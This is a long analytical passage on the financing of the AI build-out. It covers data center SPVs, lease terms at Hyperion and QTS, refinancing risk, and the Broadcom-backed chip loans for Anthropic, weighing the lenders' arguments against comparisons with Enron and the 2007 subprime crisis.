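Gene Marks, a columnist with a background in accounting, replied in The Guardian in August with *Is there a pending AI 'debt bomb' crisis?* (Marks, 2026). He argues that the companies disclose these arrangements, that such arrangements have a long history and that the money pays for real buildings and equipment. He cites as a precedent Centocor, a biotechnology company and former client, which developed drugs through partnerships whose debt stayed off its balance sheet. Some of the drugs failed without causing a market panic.

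Marks is right to distinguish data center special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) from fraud. Enron's finance chief ran some of its SPVs and profited from them, and several depended on Enron's own shares to stay solvent. A data center SPV owns a building that lenders can inspect, and a technology company has to disclose large leases that haven't started.

His precedent is weaker because the biotechnology partnerships raised hundreds of millions of dollars in total, while Hyperion alone raised $27 billion. Disclosure also doesn't reduce the rent, and Marks accepts that some lenders will lose money.

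One part of the Enron comparison still holds after his reply. Bloomberg columnist Paul Davies, quoted in International Business Times, warned that the credit ratings of data center bonds depend on the hyperscalers that guarantee the bonds. If a hyperscaler weakens, so does its guarantee, possibly when lenders need it most. Enron's promises to its SPVs failed in much the same way when its share price fell. Meta can pay its bills from its large advertising business, which makes such a failure far less likely but not impossible.

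Enron's collapse, like the telecom bust, caused no banking crisis, so even a fair comparison with Enron wouldn't contradict Khaira.

### How it compares with the mortgages of 2007

Americans owed roughly $10.6 trillion on their home mortgages at the end of 2007, of which about $1.3 trillion was subprime. By the rough total above, AI debt is about an eighth of all home mortgage debt at that time, and about as large as the subprime part.

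In today's dollars, however, subprime debt in 2007 was about $2 trillion. It equaled about 9% of US GDP, whereas AI debt equals about 4%.

AI debt looks more worrying if we compare the pace of borrowing. Lenders made around $600 billion of subprime loans in 2006, close to the peak of that boom. By October 2026, the Fed had counted more than $680 billion of new AI debt that year, though a dollar was worth less than in 2006.

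But as 樊 (2026) notes in *美联储重磅报告*, subprime borrowers had weak credit, while investment-grade technology companies issued most of the AI debt in the Fed's count. A fairer comparison with subprime is the $545 billion below the hyperscaler bonds in Hepp's table, about a quarter of the inflation-adjusted subprime total. Even this probably overstates the amount of weak debt, because many of the project loans rely on rent from hyperscalers.

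American mortgage debt doubled in the six years before 2007, and when house prices fell across the country, people with good credit defaulted too. In 2026, by contrast, total business debt was slowly shrinking relative to the economy, even though AI companies were borrowing heavily. Business debt was still high by historical standards, however.

The amount lent limits what lenders can lose on the loans themselves. A severe loss of 30% on $1.3 trillion would be $390 billion. In Hepp's own stress test, losses reach at most $140 billion.

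The size of such a loss is a poor guide to whether it would cause a banking crisis. In July 2007, Ben Bernanke, then Fed chairman, told Congress that some estimates of subprime losses ran from $50 billion to $100 billion, which seemed manageable. Investors had lost about $5 trillion in the dot-com crash a few years earlier, and no banking crisis followed. The mortgage losses started smaller but did more damage because heavily indebted banks and other firms held so much of the mortgage debt.

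Khaira's comparison could also soon be out of date. If companies kept borrowing at the 2026 pace and all the new debt added to the total, AI debt would pass $2 trillion, the size of subprime in today's money, before the end of 2027.

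## Do long leases make data center loans safe?

A long lease protects a lender well if demand for AI drops, as long as the building opens on time and the tenant can keep paying. It gives much less protection if the loan comes due when borrowing has become expensive. Lenders still usually cite their leases when people worry about the amount of AI debt.

### How a building gets its money

Take a data center that costs $1 billion, not counting the chips, which the tenant usually pays for separately. The money typically arrives in this order:

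1. The developer finds land and a supply of electricity, then signs a tenant, often before construction begins.
2. The developer puts in $200 million and borrows $800 million from banks or a private credit fund. There is no rent yet, so part of the money has to cover interest.
3. The building opens and the tenant starts to pay. After the landlord's costs, the building earns $75 million a year.
4. The developer takes out a longer loan, or sells bonds that the rent will repay, and uses the money to pay off the construction loan.

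The construction lender therefore gets its money back from the next lender, not the tenant. The next lender cares most about the lease. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, argues that the credit rating of such a bond "is, in substance, a rating of the lease".

Lenders like "triple-net" leases best. Under these, the tenant pays the taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as the rent, so the landlord's income is almost as predictable as interest on a bond. Rating agencies count the years the tenant has committed to and give little or no credit for extensions the tenant can decline. A 5-year lease with two 5-year options is worth far less to a lender than a 15-year lease.

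Clifford Chance gets paid to draft these leases, so it has a reason to stress their importance. But it also concedes that the tenant's credit and any guarantee behind the rent limit a bond's credit quality, however well the lease is drafted.

### The lenders' case

Marc Lipschultz, co-chief executive of Blue Owl, says his firm's leases generally run 15 to 20 years, with a rent increase every year. EconoTimes reports that Ares leases its buildings to hyperscalers in advance for 12 to 15 years, with no right to terminate. Blackstone's executives say most of their data centers have initial lease terms of 15 to 20 years. They also say 96% of the companies on the other side of their contracts are investment grade, with an average market value of $2.5 trillion.

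Gray made the same case at a finance summit in November, according to 金融界. He contrasted data center construction with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies built first and hoped customers would come.

The argument is good. Unlike the owners of unused fiber-optic cable, a landlord with a 15-year lease to a hyperscaler is owed rent whether or not the hyperscaler's AI products sell. If they don't, the hyperscaler's shareholders lose money, but the landlord's lender keeps getting paid.

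The figures are less reassuring than they sound because an average market value of $2.5 trillion doesn't show how strong the weakest tenant is, and "investment grade" covers a wide range. Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) reported that S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, one step above junk. Oracle still counts as investment grade, as Microsoft does, but one more cut would make it a junk-rated tenant, and a company's credit can change a lot in 15 years.

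Blackstone's figure is also for the initial term of most leases, but a lender needs to know how long a particular lease has left. Bisnow's *Blackstone's QTS Lands $1.5B Loan To Refinance Data Center Properties* describes a Georgia building that QTS, Blackstone's data center company, finished in 2023 for a single tenant. When QTS refinanced it in 2025, the lease had 5.2 years left, plus two options to extend.

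Outsiders can check few of these claims because the leases are private, though they learn more when an owner sells bonds. Two of the largest deals of late 2025 relied much less on long leases than you would expect from what the lenders say.

### Hyperion's four-year lease

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will draw about two gigawatts of power. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture building it, and Meta owns 20% (Meta, 2025).

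Meta is the only tenant, but it has signed for only four years. After that it can leave or extend, for up to 20 years in total. Hyperscalers typically sign for at least ten years, according to Bisnow. Meta's rent for the first four years is about $12.3 billion, while Blue Owl's side of the venture sold $27.3 billion of bonds. Even if bondholders received all of that rent, Meta could leave with more than $21 billion of the debt unpaid.

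The value of the campus might not cover the debt either. The bonds raised slightly more than the roughly $27 billion the campus will cost, presumably because they also have to cover interest until rent starts in 2029. In the example above, the owner's $200 million takes the first losses, but Hyperion's bondholders have lent about as much as the campus will cost.

They were willing to do so because Meta gave a residual value guarantee, which applies if Meta leaves within the first 16 years and certain conditions are met. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. If it has declined to $20 billion when Meta leaves, and the campus is worth $12 billion, Meta would pay the $8 billion difference.

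The guarantee appears to cover every date Meta could leave. Meta (2026) describes a later, similar deal in El Paso, Texas, with an initial four-year lease and four extensions, for a total of 20 years. If Hyperion works the same way, Meta can leave after 4, 8, 12 or 16 years, and the guarantee applies each time. If it stays beyond year 16, it owes rent until about 2049, when the bonds fall due.

Meta has also taken on most of the construction risk. If the campus opens late, Meta must still pay the full rent and gets the money back gradually as credits, according to *Study*, a blog post by the investor findvalue23. Meta also pays any costs beyond 105% of the budget.

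With all these promises in place, S&P gave the bonds an A+, as shown on the page for S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. According to findvalue23, that is one step below Meta's own rating, yet the bonds paid 6.58% when Meta's bonds due in 2053 cost it 5.44%. So bondholders earned over a percentage point more for taking what is largely the risk of lending to Meta.

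Meta accepted the higher cost in a deal that kept the debt off its balance sheet. Its auditor, EY, approved this treatment but flagged it as a critical audit matter, a label for the judgments auditors find hardest. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) argues that the accounting fits poorly with what bondholders believe they bought. Meta considers a payment under the guarantee improbable and has recorded no liability for it, while the bondholders rely on the guarantee. Both positions can be right, because Meta won't owe anything under the guarantee if it keeps renting.

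A strong guarantee doesn't keep bond prices from falling. In February 2026 investors were paying $107 for every $100 of Hyperion debt, according to PREA Quarterly's *Data center financing* (2026). In July, BlackRock sold $12.55 billion of bonds for El Paso and had to offer 7.534%, a rate more typical of junk bonds. Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026) put that rate about 0.4 percentage points above the yield on a Hyperion bond, which implies a Hyperion yield of about 7.1%. The Hyperion bond pays 6.58%, so a 7.1% yield means its price had fallen below the original $100.

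Capacity found no decline in Meta's own credit. Technology companies had sold so many bonds that buyers wanted higher interest rates. Orders for the El Paso bonds came to 1.6 times the amount on offer, compared with a norm of about four times that year. The price of the Hyperion bonds mattered to investors who needed to sell in July, though those who planned to hold them until 2049 could ignore it.

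### Ten QTS data centers with 690 customers

QTS's $3.46 billion deal in November 2025 was a commercial mortgage-backed security (CMBS). In a CMBS, banks make a mortgage loan and pass it to a trust, which sells bonds to investors and repays them from the borrower's payments. Here, 11 banks lent against ten data centers. The loan was the largest CMBS loan of the year, according to Commercial Observer's *The 10 Biggest CMBS Loans of 2025*, and it repaid an earlier one from 2021.

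CoStar News' *AI boom fuels record-shattering $3.46 billion Blackstone data center deal* (2025) reported that these ten buildings have more than 690 customers and that investment-grade tenants pay only 53.5% of the rent. Blackstone's 96% figure could still be true of its whole portfolio, but holders of these bonds have a claim only on these ten buildings.

Having many tenants offers a different kind of safety. Sarah McDonald of Goldman Sachs, quoted in The New York Times' *Debt Has Entered the A.I. Boom* (2025), said investors can lend against a building with one strong tenant and a long lease, or against one with thousands of smaller tenants, most of them probably with weaker credit and short leases. Losing one tenant hardly matters in the second kind of building, but if rents fall across the market, its tenants can soon renegotiate or move out.

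The loan looks fairly cautious. The buildings bring in $331.2 million a year after costs. At the initial interest rate of 6.25%, interest comes to about $216 million a year, so the income covers it 1.53 times. The rating firm Morningstar DBRS valued the buildings at $5.62 billion, so their value could fall by 38% and still cover the debt. Since 2021, the income had risen 23%, while the loan had grown only 8%.

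The value of the whole pool rose 18% in those four years, but three buildings that make up nearly half of it lost value during an AI boom. The largest, in Atlanta, fell 9.5% to $1.82 billion because that market had too much space. Dan McNamara, who runs a hedge fund that invests in CMBS, pointed out that all the buildings in such a deal are similar and belong to one company. He warned that investors could take large losses if AI chips were obsolete in five years.

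The loan can also last five years at most, so QTS will have to refinance by the end of 2030. QTS pays only interest, at a floating rate, for the first two years and can then extend the loan for one year up to three times, according to CommercialSearch's *Blackstone’s QTS to Close $3.5B Data Center Refi* (2025). CommercialSearch's *Blackstone’s QTS Eyes $2.1B for Data Center Trio* reported that QTS sought another $2.1 billion in February 2026 on the same schedule.

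Some of QTS's debt does match Gray's description. In July 2026, KBRA (2026), another rating agency, gave an A+ to $3.25 billion of loans on 12 QTS data centers. Investment-grade hyperscalers rent all of them, on initial terms of 15 to 20 years. The same owner therefore has two sets of buildings with very different tenants, and an investor has to know which set backs a particular bond.

### When the rent stops or never starts

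A long lease can still be easy to leave. In Chicago Booth, Hepp gives the example of a 10-year contract that the customer can cancel after 90 days. Clifford Chance advises developers never to let a tenant leave simply because it wants to, and to make any right to leave conditional on a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt. Ares says its tenants have no such right.

Some leases also let the tenant pay less rent, or even leave, if the utility cuts the power or delivers it late. Clifford Chance considers power the main risk in a data center and wants leases to limit the rent reduction and rule out termination.

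Tenants on a large campus may also come to prefer the newer buildings, and Academy Securities advises investors to watch for early termination clauses in leases on the older ones. If a tenant moved to a newer building, the developer could keep the tenant while the older building's lenders lost it.

Delay is a problem even when the tenant wants to stay. In research published on October 27, 2026, Moody's warned that late construction, a late power supply or a tenant that isn't ready can postpone the rent and make refinancing harder. Even a finished building, it noted, may have no electricity or no paying users. If the $1 billion data center opens nine months late, interest on the $800 million loan at 6.5% costs another $39 million, more than half of one year's income. The construction loan may also fall due before the borrower has any rent to show the next lender.

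Some hyperscalers have agreed to bear this risk. Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, called data center finance fragile in a 2025 paper. He told PREA Quarterly in 2026 that he had since seen a deal in which the hyperscaler would cover construction overruns and start paying rent even without a power connection. In weaker deals, Clifford Chance writes, the hyperscaler provides support only once the rent begins, or provides none at all. The bondholders then carry the construction risk, and the bonds get a junk rating.

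More of these bonds now depend on rent from tenants that aren't hyperscalers. Companies sold $26.6 billion of junk bonds for American AI projects in the first four months of 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026). A joint venture of Fluidstack, a cloud startup, sold $5.7 billion of bonds in one sale. CoreWeave had promised $56 billion of rent over about a decade, PREA Quarterly reports. Even with a long lease, CoreWeave can pay the rent only if it stays in business.

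A hyperscaler can strengthen such a lease by guaranteeing a smaller tenant's rent. Clifford Chance compares two similar projects by one developer that sold bonds about six weeks apart. The Texas project was leased to a hyperscaler, and the Louisiana project was leased to an unrated tenant with a hyperscaler's guarantee. The Texas bonds paid about 0.2 percentage points less interest. The projects differed in other ways, but investors seem to have considered the guarantee nearly as good as a hyperscaler's own lease.

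### When the loan ends before the lease

Suppose the $1 billion data center opens on time and a hyperscaler pays every bill. The building earns $75 million a year after operating costs and carries an $800 million loan at 6.5%. Interest is $52 million a year, so the income covers it 1.44 times. The loan is interest-only and falls due after five years, when the lease has ten years left.

By then, the interest rate for such loans has risen to 9%, and lenders want income of at least 1.3 times the interest. They will therefore lend at most about $641 million, on which the interest is $57.7 million a year. The owner still owes $800 million and has to find the other $159 million, even though the tenant never missed a payment.

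| Interest rate at maturity | Largest new loan | Gap the owner must fill |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | $888 million | none |
| 7.2% | $801 million | none |
| 8% | $721 million | $79 million |
| 9% | $641 million | $159 million |

The gap appears at a rate just above 7.2%, less than a percentage point higher than the original rate. For comparison, the El Paso bonds that BlackRock sold in July 2026 yielded about a point more than the Hyperion bonds did when they were sold nine months earlier.

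Annual rent increases, like those in Blue Owl's leases, help a lot but don't remove the problem. If the building's income grows 2.5% a year, it reaches about $85 million after five years. Lenders will then offer $725 million at 9%, which shrinks the gap to $75 million.

The owner can fill the gap with the $23 million a year left after interest, or $115 million over five years, though it may already have paid that out to its investors. It can also add new money, borrow from a junior lender at a higher rate, ask the old lender for more time, or sell the building. At $800 million, a buyer would earn 9.4% a year before interest, barely more than the cost of borrowing, so the building might sell for less.

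If the owner does nothing, it defaults. The lender may still recover everything, but it has to sell a building it never wanted to own. An owner with plenty of other money, such as a Blackstone fund, will probably pay to keep a building with ten years of good rent ahead of it, but a small developer may not be able to.

The QTS loan works in much the same way. If lenders required income of 1.3 times the interest, the present income would support a new loan of the same size at any rate up to about 7.4%. At 9%, the new loan would be about $630 million too small to repay the old one. The current loan has a floating rate, so QTS's interest bill can also rise long before the loan is due, unless QTS has bought protection against rising rates.

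Moody's expects a large volume of loans to fall due between 2027 and 2029 across AI and many other industries. Data center owners will be competing with borrowers in those industries for new loans. Owners whose buildings are behind schedule will be in the worst position, because they will have to refinance without any rent coming in.

Some lenders have started to structure loans to avoid the problem. The deal that Arun described replaces the construction loan and the later loan with a single one that lasts as long as the data center. He had worried about many loans falling due at once. He thinks that danger has receded for the strongest borrowers, but he remains concerned about weaker ones.

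Another design gives the owner more time to repay. KBRA describes a loan on an Ohio data center that the owner is expected to repay after ten years. If it can't, the loan continues for up to ten more, and all cash left after the initial interest goes to paying down the debt. The building's only tenant is a hyperscaler whose lease runs to July 2045, according to KBRA. If a bad year in the bond market kept the owner from refinancing, the owner would lose its profits but keep the building.

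A long loan at a fixed rate moves the risk of higher rates from the owner to the lender. When rates on AI debt rose in 2026, Meta's venture at Hyperion didn't have to refinance, but its bonds were worth less than their holders had paid.

One long lease may not be enough to repay a data center loan. If the $1 billion building's income stayed flat and all of it went to the lender, the $800 million loan would take about 19 years to repay. At the end of a 15-year lease, the borrower would still owe $244 million, and the lender would depend on someone wanting to lease or buy a 15-year-old data center.

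## What protects a lender when the collateral is chips?

A lender who finances chips relies first on payments from the customer who has agreed to rent them, and only then on what the chips would sell for. A 15-year-old data center still has land, a building and a power connection that another tenant can use, but a chip of that age is probably scrap, so the lender has to get its money back within a few years. In two large deals for Anthropic in 2026, the chip supplier also promised to cover any shortfall for the senior lenders.

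### How a chip loan works

The borrower is usually an SPV that owns the chips and little else. It signs a contract to rent the chips for several years to a customer, such as an AI developer or a hyperscaler. The SPV borrows most of the money for the chips, gets the rest from its owner and puts the chips in a data center. The customer's rent pays the running costs, the interest and an instalment of the loan, and the owner keeps anything left over.

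The instalments matter a lot because a chip lender can't count on the chips still being worth much when the loan falls due, so it wants part of the loan back every year or even every month. The $800 million building loan in the earlier example was interest-only, which a lender can accept if the building will still be worth a lot at the end of the loan.

If the customer stops paying, the lender can seize the chips and sell them. This is difficult because the chips often sit in a data center owned by another company, which expects its own rent. The chips also earn nothing without power and cooling, so the lender may do better to leave them running and look for a new customer, even at a lower rent.

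The first protection is the customer's contract, because the payments under it can cover the whole loan. As long as the customer pays, the lender doesn't need to know what a used chip is worth. The second protection is reselling the chips, and how well that works depends on why the customer stopped paying. If the customer lost out to a rival, the rival will probably want the chips, but if demand for AI has dropped, other customers may be giving up chips too, and the lender has to sell into a falling market.

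### Debt against resale value

For example, an SPV might borrow $700 million to help buy $1 billion of chips, then repay the loan in five yearly installments of $140 million, plus interest. The table shows what the lender could recover if the customer stopped paying after one, two or three years.

| Years since purchase | Debt left | Chip value, falling 35% a year | Chip value, falling 50% a year | Lender's shortfall at 50% |
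|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $560 million | $650 million | $500 million | $60 million |
| 2 | $420 million | $423 million | $250 million | $170 million |
| 3 | $280 million | $275 million | $125 million | $155 million |

If the chips lose 35% of their value each year, they are worth about as much as the debt after two and three years, and the lender is never short by more than about $5 million. If they lose 50% each year, the lender is short on every date, and the shortfall after two years is $170 million. At an interest rate of 8%, that is about equal to the $168 million the lender would earn over the full five years of the loan.

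The lender also has to sell quickly. If the customer stops paying just after the first instalment and the sale takes another year, the SPV still owes $560 million plus about $45 million of interest. Even at the slower rate of decline, the chips are worth only $423 million at that point, which leaves the lender $182 million short.

Idle chips lose value too. At 35% a year, chips that wait six months for a power connection lose almost a fifth of their value before they earn any rent. The construction delays that Moody's warned about therefore harm a chip lender even more than a lender on the building.

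A shorter loan would remedy this. If the SPV repaid the $700 million in three years, the chips would cover the remaining debt after each payment, even if they lost half their value every year. But to pay its lender in the first year, the SPV would need $289 million from the customer, compared with $196 million on the five-year loan. Only a customer with plenty of cash, or great confidence in its future sales, would agree to pay that much.

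Many lenders seem to be choosing short loans anyway. The trading firm Citadel Securities expects most chip debt to run for three to five years, according to 金融界's *黑石欲再筹360亿美元押注Anthropic* (2026). The firm forecasts that companies could issue more than $500 billion of such debt by 2028, half of it in that year. The article warns that many borrowers could then have to refinance at about the same time. Instalment loans carry much less of this risk because little is left to refinance at the end.

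### How fast do chips lose value?

Hepp writes in Chicago Booth that nobody yet knows what a used AI chip is worth. Large sales of used chips are rare, and the price of a few hundred is a poor guide to what a lender would get for a hundred thousand. The evidence of their value comes mostly from company accounts and rental prices.

Arun told PREA Quarterly that a GPU's useful life might be as short as three years. Many companies say five, and hyperscalers spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. Under a six-year schedule, $1 billion of chips would be listed at $500 million after three years, but if their resale price fell 35% a year, they would sell for about $275 million. The accounts aren't necessarily wrong, because they reflect how long the owner expects to use the chips, but a lender who has seized the chips needs to find a buyer for them.

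The hyperscalers also disagree about how long servers last. Early in 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years at about the same time.

Rental prices fell fast in the first part of the boom. In 2023, most AI companies wanted Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, and renting one could cost as much as $8 an hour. By mid-2025, smaller cloud companies were charging $2 to $3, a decline of roughly 40% to 50% a year. Amazon's list price fell more slowly, with a 44% cut in June 2025, less than two years after it began renting out H100 machines. The example's faster rate of decline is therefore quite realistic, although the 2023 prices reflected a severe shortage and were bound to come down.

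But prices don't always fall. In January 2026, Amazon raised the price by about 15% for reserving machines with the H200, a chip closely related to the H100. By then, Nvidia had been selling a much faster generation of chips for about a year.

Reports from CoreWeave and Google support the argument that scarcity keeps old chips earning. When customers can't get enough new chips, they use old ones for easier work, such as running smaller models. The owner has already paid for an old chip, so it is worth running as long as the rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep. In November 2025, CoreWeave's chief executive said that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Google executive Amin Vahdat said the same month that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. Both companies rent out computing, so they benefit when people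 believe that chips last, but the rentals themselves are good evidence.

The argument is weaker if electricity is scarcer than chips. A new chip does more work with the same power, so a data center that can't get more electricity may earn more by replacing old chips that still work. Nvidia now releases a new design every year, which gives owners a reason to replace their chips more often. Arun says the technology companies are reducing the value of their own equipment by racing to buy the latest.

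All these prices also come from a boom, while a lender is most likely to seize chips in a slump. The H200's higher price in January 2026 shows that chips can hold their value when computing is scarce, but it gives a lender little idea of what they would fetch in a glut.

### Apollo and Blackstone's $35 billion deal

In June 2026 Apollo and Blackstone arranged $35 billion of debt to buy TPUs for Anthropic to rent. Broadcom (2026), which develops the chips with Google and supplies them, announced the deal as the first on a new financing platform. The money would pay for more than one gigawatt of computing, in data centers linked to Fluidstack, starting in mid-2026. *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026), from Apollo's lawyers Latham & Watkins, describes the money as committed in advance and drawn over several years.

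Apollo's structured finance unit, Atlas SP, owns the SPV that buys the chips. The debt comes in three classes of notes, which are similar to bonds. Quartz (2026) gives their interest rates, and 董 (2026), in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, gives their sizes and some of the buyers.

| Layer | Size | Interest | Broadcom covers a shortfall? | Known buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes (senior) | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Banks |
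| A2 notes (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Institutions, including Athene |
| B notes (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Unclear |
| Owner's money | $0.8 billion | Whatever remains | No | Atlas SP |

Apollo led the deal and owns the borrower. It also manages some of the money lent to the borrower, because Athene is Apollo's own insurance company. Apollo and Blackstone sold about half of the total debt to other investors, which makes it hard to know how much risk each firm's clients kept. Quartz reports that investors paid full price for the B notes, while 李 reports in *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户* that they paid 98 to 99 cents on the dollar.

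As the owner, Atlas SP put in $800 million, only about 2% of what the SPV raised, whereas the owner in the invented loan paid for 30% of the chips. Together with the B notes, that money forms a 15% cushion beneath the senior notes. Chips that lose 35% of their value a year would lose 15% in less than five months. Rent would repay some of the debt in that time, but the chips alone would still be poor protection for the senior notes.

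Broadcom's promise makes up for this. If Anthropic stops paying for long enough, the SPV sells the chips and the senior lenders take the proceeds. If the proceeds don't cover what the SPV owes them, Broadcom pays the whole difference, but it owes the B noteholders nothing.

In its quarterly report, Broadcom describes the arrangement as a backstop for the customer's lease payments over five years. Broadcom's exposure grows as the chips go into service and shrinks as the customer pays rent. The maximum is $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of senior notes, presumably because Anthropic will have paid some rent before the last chips arrive. After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or sell the equipment, which would reduce its losses.

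Meta made a similar promise to the Hyperion bondholders, but Meta was the tenant. Here, as with Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity, the guarantor is the supplier, which profits from selling the chips.

The senior lenders therefore lent mainly on Broadcom's credit, and the notes received private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range. The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Seniority explains some of the difference, but Broadcom's promise clearly saved Anthropic a lot of rent.

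Anthropic's contract is the first protection for everyone involved. According to 董, Anthropic's ability to pay looked strong in the short run because it had raised $65 billion from investors the month before. Over five years, its ability to pay depends on whether it can earn enough from its models.

### How $36 billion became $63 billion

金融界 reported that by early August Blackstone was sounding out investors about a second deal for Anthropic's TPUs, worth at least $36 billion. Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* that the amount under discussion was more than $60 billion.

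Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced the deal on October 26 at $63 billion. Another new SPV will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. The three banks are arranging the senior (first-lien) debt, and Blackstone is the only firm committed to the junior (second-lien) debt. Broadcom again supports only the senior debt.

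The senior debt is about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, according to Reuters sources cited in KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. This leaves roughly $19.5 billion of second-lien debt. The banks plan to sell about half of the senior debt to buyers of investment-grade bonds, according to 金融界's *博通与美银黑石等达成630亿美元交易，为Anthropic采购芯片提供融资* (2026).

Eleven days after the end of the conference where Khaira dismissed the comparison with 2008, Blackstone took on the riskier part of one of the largest AI loans ever made. The size of the junior debt changes who would lose money first. The next table shows what would happen in each deal if Anthropic stopped paying after one year. For simplicity, it assumes that the SPV spent all the money it raised on chips at the start and has repaid a fifth of every class of debt.

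| Deal and fall in chip value | Sale of chips | Owed to senior lenders | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, 35% | $22.9 billion | $24.0 billion | $1.1 billion | nothing of $3.6 billion |
| June, 50% | $17.6 billion | $24.0 billion | $6.4 billion | nothing of $3.6 billion |
| October, 35% | $41.0 billion | $34.8 billion | nothing | $6.2 billion of $15.6 billion |
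| October, 50% | $31.5 billion | $34.8 billion | $3.3 billion | nothing of $15.6 billion |

The second-lien money in October protects Broadcom as well as the banks. Even if the chips lost half their value in a year, Broadcom would pay only $3.3 billion, while the junior lenders would lose all $15.6 billion. Most of that loss would fall on the clients whose money Blackstone invested, unless Blackstone had sold the debt. The junior lenders will do well if Anthropic pays its rent for five years, and Blackstone may have good reason to expect that. But they have much less protection than the phrase "backed by Broadcom" suggests.

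### Is Broadcom's promise weakest when lenders need it?

Hepp objects that Broadcom's credit depends on selling AI chips, so its promise is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic might stop paying, used chips would be cheap, and Broadcom would be losing sales at the same time. He compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that guaranteed mortgage securities before 2008. When the mortgages went bad, the insurers owed so much that their own ratings collapsed, and their guarantees turned out to be worth far less than investors had assumed.

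The objection is much stronger for an industry-wide slump than for trouble at Anthropic alone. If Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI or Google, Broadcom would still be selling chips and could easily afford to pay. It might not have to pay much, because it knows who else wants such chips and can take over the lease. A bank that seized the same equipment would find it far harder to find another user. TPUs have fewer possible buyers than GPUs, since most AI software outside Google is written for Nvidia's chips.

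Broadcom also has a large business that doesn't depend on AI chips, whereas the bond insurers had no comparable second source of income. In the quarter that ended on May 3, 2026, Broadcom's infrastructure software, which companies use to run their computer systems, earned $5.6 billion in operating income. At that rate, software alone would earn $29 billion, the maximum from the June deal, in about 15 months, before interest, tax and some large costs such as employees' stock awards.

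They also charged small fees for large guarantees, while Broadcom earns a profit on every chip it helps a customer buy. If it kept 30% of the $35 billion as profit, it would have about $10 billion to put toward a possible $29 billion payment. A modest payment to the lenders would then be like selling the chips at a discount, as long as Broadcom hadn't already paid the profit out to its shareholders.

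These replies are convincing for a single deal of $35 billion, but less so as Broadcom makes more promises. The October deal adds about $43.5 billion, which brings the maximum to roughly $72 billion, or more than three years of software income. The two maximums may not come at the same time, and Broadcom would owe that much only if the chips were nearly worthless. But in a slump, it could also owe its suppliers for parts just as its customers stopped buying chips. In May, Broadcom had $128 billion of unconditional purchase commitments, mostly for inventory and nearly all due in its 2027 and 2028 financial years.

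Broadcom is also lending Anthropic money to pay rent on AI chips. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reported on October 1 that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing warned of potential conflicts of interest from the loan. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. This lets Anthropic delay paying interest, but a $10 billion debt would grow to $15.4 billion after five years.

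The $42 billion shouldn't simply be added to the guarantees. When Anthropic pays rent with money from Broadcom, the debt that Broadcom guarantees shrinks and Anthropic owes Broadcom more. Lenders to the SPV gain from this, since they get paid in cash while Broadcom waits to be repaid. But it also makes the contract a less independent protection, because Anthropic would find it harder to pay if Broadcom, which had been funding part of the rent, got into trouble.

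Moody's takes a view between Hepp's and the lenders'. According to KSL, it called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom did several such deals in a short time. The second deal came less than five months after the first and was almost twice as large.

Broadcom wants the platform to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028, while the June deal financed only a little over one. If Broadcom backed all 20 on the June terms, its maximum obligations would total nearly $580 billion. It would never owe that much at once, because rent would pay off the early deals while the later ones were starting. Still, Broadcom couldn't plausibly keep promises on that scale in a slump, and lenders to the later deals would have to rely much more on Anthropic's rent and the price of used chips.

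## Will demand for computing be enough to repay the debt?

At 2026 prices, demand is probably strong enough for a new data center's revenue to cover its cost, but with little to spare. Much of that revenue comes from a few AI developers that still rely on investors.

### Gray's case that customers are waiting

Gray made much the same argument in September, October and November 2026. He says AI customers are already there and builders can't keep up, whereas in a bubble companies build first and hope customers will come. In an interview covered in The Brussels Times' *AI investments are anything but a bubble, says Blackstone boss* (2026), he said nobody is building a one-gigawatt data center on speculation.

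His evidence comes largely from companies that Blackstone owns. He told CNBC, in an interview excerpted in Blackstone's *In the News*, that their demand for large language models had risen sevenfold in six months. By November he was saying that their spending on AI models had risen 20-fold in a year, 金融界 reported. He said they were willing to pay because uses such as writing code and dealing with customers brought real financial benefits.

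Such multiples depend a lot on the starting point, since a company whose bill goes from $50,000 to $1 million has also raised its spending 20-fold. Blackstone also encourages the spending. It founded Ode, a consulting company, with Anthropic to help businesses adopt AI, and Gray said on October 22 that Ode couldn't keep up with its customers, according to 钛媒体's *黑石总裁反驳人工智能泡沫论* (2026). The growth is probably real, but companies whose owner is pushing them to use AI may not be typical.

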